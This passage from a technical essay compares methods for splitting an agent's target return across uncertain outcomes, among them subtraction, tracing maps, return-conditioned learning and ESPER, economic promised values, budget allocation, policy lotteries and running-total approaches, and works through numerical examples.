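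Subtraction is a valid split when the remainder, e(a) − f(s, a, s′), is feasible at every successor. If the agent adopts the remainder as its new aspiration, Delta plus that aspiration equals e(a) whichever successor occurs, so the successor condition holds and the step adds nothing to the variance. If an action has only one possible outcome, the remainder is always feasible and subtraction is the only valid split, so the two methods agree in a deterministic world.

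Subtracting the received Delta from the aspiration and using the tracing map can give different results when transitions are random. Suppose an action brings a Delta of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the agent can then collect any amount from 0 to 2. The action's feasible interval is 5 to 7, and the agent aspires to 5.5. Subtraction gives a new aspiration of 5.5 after a Delta of 0 and −4.5 after a Delta of 10. Neither is feasible, so clipping moves them to 2 and 0. The tracing map gives 0.5 in both cases, because 5.5 is a quarter of the way from 5 to 7 and 0.5 is a quarter of the way from 0 to 2.

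| Rule | Total after Delta 0 | Total after Delta 10 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract and clip | 2 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Tracing map | 0.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| Valid split with the least variance | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 20.25 |

Subtracting and clipping misses the target because clipping lowers one remainder by 3.5 and raises the other by 4.5. The average also hardly changes with the target. Every target from 2 to 10 gives an average of 6, and a user who wants an average of 5.5 would have to set a target of 1.

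However, individual episodes end closer to 5.5 with subtraction than with either split. The mean squared distance from 5.5 is 16.25 with subtraction, 25 with the tracing map and 20.25 with the best split. For a one-off task, the user may therefore prefer subtraction.

The published methods are cruder than this example. Srivastava and colleagues clip the desired return only from above, and only when they evaluate the agent. The pseudocode by Chen and colleagues doesn't clip at all. A network that receives an infeasible request has to extrapolate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training doesn't constrain what the network does when the requested return is far above any in the data.

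### Learning from lucky episodes

These networks have a second problem, unrelated to how they update the target. They learn which actions came before an outcome, but some of those actions led to it only by luck.

Suppose the recorded shoppers walk, take the bus and stay at home equally often, and buy one or two packs equally often. Of the trips that ended with three apples, three-fifths began with a walk and two-fifths with a successful bus ride. An agent that imitates these trips when asked for three apples takes the bus two-fifths of the time, although a third of its rides will fail. It gets 2.6 apples on average, however much data it has, while an agent that always walks could get exactly three. No recorded trip matches a request for 2.5 apples.

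In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) demonstrated the problem using a gamble that loses 2.5 on average but sometimes pays 1, next to a safe action that always pays 1. If the data contain every action equally often, an agent asked for 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. They also proved that, with unlimited data, such an agent can reliably deliver the requested outcome exactly when the recorded episodes with that outcome show the same transition probabilities as the data as a whole. Trips with three apples fail this test because the bus always gets through in them.

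Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the recorded episodes into groups and labels each episode with its group's average return. A second network is trained to predict the next state using the group assignment, and ESPER's training penalizes assignments that improve those predictions. The groups therefore come to reflect the agent's actions rather than its luck. For example, shoppers who walked and bought one pack would form a group with an average of three apples.

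On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, ESPER raised the highest score from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against a randomizing opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. It also achieved returns that better matched the requested ones. With this change, the target is an expected Total, as it is for an aspiration-based agent.

Later work has mostly clarified when the original method is good enough. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes the failures to a mismatch between the criterion for success and the quantity used to judge the agent. When the two agree, imitating successes improves the policy, though cautiously. This fits the apple market, where the recorded shoppers succeed 28 percent of the time and their imitator 87 percent if success means ending a trip with exactly three apples.

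Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, prove that the method gets close to the best possible behavior if the environment is close enough to deterministic. In some random environments, though, a tiny change in the transition probabilities can cause a jump in how often the agent reaches its goal. They assume finitely many states and ignore errors from limited data. They also note that Schmidhuber had already suggested using expected returns in random environments.

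Subtraction is reasonable when there are many recordings, no model, and little randomness. It does not guarantee the average in general.

### Promised values

Economists developed a similar split in the 1980s. An employer who can't observe how hard someone works can reward good results now or promise better treatment later. Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, showed that the best contract can summarize everything that has happened so far in one number, the worker's expected discounted utility from now on. This promised value corresponds to the state-aspiration.

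Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, used the same idea for games in which the players see only a noisy public outcome of each other's actions. Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, gives the central equation. A player's target payoff v has to satisfy

v = (1 − δ) · g(a) + δ · Σ P(y | a) · w(y), summed over all outcomes y

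where g(a) is the expected payoff today if the players choose the actions a, w(y) is the value promised after outcome y, and δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Apart from the discounting, this is the successor condition for single points.

The promises also have to be credible, meaning the players can achieve them in later rounds. Levin calls a set of values *self-generating* if the players can support each of its members with promises from the same set. The inclusions for reference simplices serve the same purpose, since they ensure that an agent can always split an aspiration inside one simplex into aspirations inside the next ones.

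The economic problem has one more condition: no player may gain by deviating. This determines how far apart the promises have to be. In Levin's noisy prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 2 and the other player −1. Suppose that δ is 0.9, and that the public outcome is good with probability 5/6 if both cooperate, 1/3 if one does and 1/6 if neither does. The players can then support a value of 0.625 by cooperating today and promising 0.625 after a good outcome and 0.375 after a bad one:

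0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · (5/6 · 0.625 + 1/6 · 0.375) = 0.625

A player who defects gets only 0.6125, because a bad outcome becomes more likely. If the players instead promised the average of about 0.583 after either outcome, the equation would still hold, but a defector would get 0.725. Equal promises would be fine for an aspiration-based agent and would reduce the variance, but they give the players no reason to cooperate.

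Pearce and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the promised values in an efficient equilibrium must be extreme points of the set of possible values. Extremes are useful in these games because the strongest rewards and punishments provide the strongest incentives. The SatisfIA project wants to avoid such extremes.

*Recursive Contracts and Endogenously Incomplete Markets* (Golosov, Tsyvinski and Werquin, 2016) describes applications from social insurance to government borrowing. In its basic insurance model, people's needs change at random and only they can see them, so the planner uses promises to give them a reason to report their needs honestly. If the planner could see these needs, the best amount for each person would depend only on the current need, and the planner would have no promise to remember. An aspiration-based planner has to remember its aspiration even when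 it has no one to motivate.

Promised values are the right tool when a plan depends on people who have their own interests and can deviate from it unseen. They guarantee that everyone receives the target payoff on average and that no one gains by deviating. An aspiration-based agent that relied on a shopkeeper's effort would also need the second guarantee, because its model assumes that the shopkeeper behaves in a fixed way.

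### Optimizing the split of a budget

In a constrained decision process, an agent maximizes one quantity while keeping the expected total of another, usually a cost, within a budget. Boutilier and Lu studied budgets of this kind in 2016. The agent carries the remaining budget from step to step and divides it among the possible successors, whose shares must average out to what is left. Among the valid divisions, it looks for the one with the highest expected value.

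Randomization makes this search much easier. Let V(s, b) be the highest expected value the agent can achieve from state s if it spends at most b on average. An agent that randomizes between the best policies for two budgets can get at least the average of their values for the average of their costs, so each additional euro is worth no more than the one before. The planner can therefore give each euro to the successor where it currently adds the most expected value, and it never has to take one back.

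Without randomization, a small increase in the budget may make no difference until the agent can afford another purchase. Suppose an agent ends up at one of three equally likely shops and may spend two euros on average. The first shop sells goods worth 6 for four euros. The other two each sell goods worth 4 for three euros. Since the shops are equally likely, the agent's planned spending across all three can total up to six euros.

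The first shop offers the best value, so the planner starts there. This leaves two euros, which isn't enough for either of the other shops, so the expected value is 2. Skipping the first shop and buying at both of the others would have given an expected value of 2.67. With randomization, the planner could buy at the first shop and then, with probability 2/3, at the second as well, for an expected value of 2.89.

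With many successors, finding the best combination is the *knapsack problem*, which is NP-hard. A common workaround is to round the values to a grid and go through the successors one at a time, recording the lowest cost for each total value found so far. In the example, a total value of 4 costs at least three euros, 6 costs four, 8 costs six and 10 costs seven, so 8 is the most the agent can afford. The number of recorded totals depends on how fine the grid is, not on the number of possible combinations. With this method, each successor effectively receives a demand for value instead of a budget. McMahan (2024) studies deterministic policies with such value demands.

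This approach suits tasks where more of something really is better and the user wants predictable behavior, but it brings back maximization and all the concerns about it. An aspiration-based agent avoids the knapsack problem because it only needs some valid split, which the tracing map provides directly.

If an agent must never spend more than it has, it should subtract each expense from its budget and avoid any action whose worst-case expense exceeds what remains. This keeps every episode within budget, whereas splitting the aspiration keeps only the average within budget.

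### Drawing one policy and keeping it

An agent can also avoid updating its target by drawing a policy by lottery at the start of the episode, after which it only has to remember which policy it drew. SatisfIA rejected this kind of lottery, though it also meets the target on average. It is attractive when there is no model of the environment, because ordinary reinforcement learning can produce the policies.

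Dima and colleagues compare their method with a learning approach of this type by Miryoosefi and colleagues (2019), which looks for a policy whose expected discounted rewards lie in a convex set. This approach appears to need at most on the order of 1/ε² learning passes to get within a distance ε of the set. A simplified scheme for a single feasible target z shows how such a bound can arise.

Let xₜ be the plain average of the expected Totals of the first t policies. The next policy maximizes in the direction from xₜ to z. Since z is feasible, the new policy's Total v lies at least as far in this direction as z does, so (v − z) · (z − xₜ) ≥ 0. If D is the largest distance between any two feasible points, expanding the square gives

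(t + 1)² · |xₜ₊₁ − z|² ≤ t² · |xₜ − z|² + D²

and by induction the distance after t policies is at most D/√t. Getting within ε may therefore take D²/ε² policies. With D = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000.

Dima and colleagues' method needs only enough passes to find its reference policies, and they conjecture that the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of metrics. If so, the method "might turn out to have much lower average complexity". If the policies' Totals lay in random directions around the target, the method would take five passes on average for two metrics.

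The comparison is less reliable than it looks from these numbers. The conjecture is based on simulations of random tree-shaped processes and has no proof. The 1/ε² is an upper bound, and in the simplified scheme much of it comes from giving every policy the same weight. Once d + 1 of the policies surround the target, a linear program can find weights that meet it exactly. The saving would then come from the search for suitable policies, and could apply to a lottery just as much as to a split.

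The number of passes also doesn't show how much work each pass takes. A learner has to estimate expected Totals from sampled episodes, and an estimate accurate to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes. The split is also no longer exact when the reference values are estimated. Dima and colleagues' firm guarantee, which holds after a fixed number of computational steps, applies to planning with a known model.

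### Tracking what has accumulated

Some recent methods keep a running total of the rewards. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) describes an agent that maximizes the expected value of a function W of an episode's total rewards. The agent's choice depends on the state, the rewards so far and the number of steps left. Suppose W is the product of two reward totals, and the agent can add either (1, 1) or (10, 0). The second option has a product of 0 on its own, but if the agent has already collected (0, 10), it raises W to 100, while the first raises it only to 11.

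If the user has a target, knowing the accumulated reward is equivalent to knowing how much of the target remains. But this agent plans with the true transition probabilities, so it doesn't mistake a lucky outcome for the result of skill. If W is minus the squared distance from 5.5, the agent behaves like the one that subtracts and clips in the earlier example, and gets 2 or 10. Its task is to end each episode as close to 5.5 as possible, so an average of 6 is not an error.

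The method takes a lot of computation because there are many possible running totals. Peng and colleagues round the totals to a grid and prove that the resulting policy is close to the best one, provided W is smooth and the number of metrics is fixed. With ten steps, rewards of at most 1 per step and a spacing of 0.1, there are about 10,000 grid points for two metrics and a trillion for six. The smoothness condition rules out the most obvious way to reward a target range, which is setting W to 1 inside the range and 0 outside.

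Running totals are of little use in a task that never ends, because they can grow forever. Discounting is the usual remedy, and it would also stop the endless postponement that can make the split fail in a process with loops. Suppose apples tomorrow count only 0.9 times as much as apples today. If an agent that aspires to three apples waits a day, its aspiration rises to 3/0.9, or 3.33. If no shopping trip brings more than six apples, a seventh day of waiting would raise the aspiration to an infeasible 6.27, so the agent has to go shopping before then.

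d'Almeida and Mossé (2026), in *Design Principles for Tabular Multi-Policy MORL in Infinite Horizons*, object that discounting favors early rewards and so changes which trade-offs look best. Their learner gives each course of action a label instead. Suppose two plans with Totals of (4, 1) and (1, 4) begin with the same move. In the next state, the agent can't tell from its surroundings which plan it is following, so it looks up its label in a table that lists the next action and the next label. The agent never subtracts anything, so the table still works when rewards keep accumulating. But it contains only the plans that the learner has found and kept, and the learner discards any plan that another one beats on every metric. A user can choose among the remaining plans, but can't ask for a moderate amount that none of them provides.
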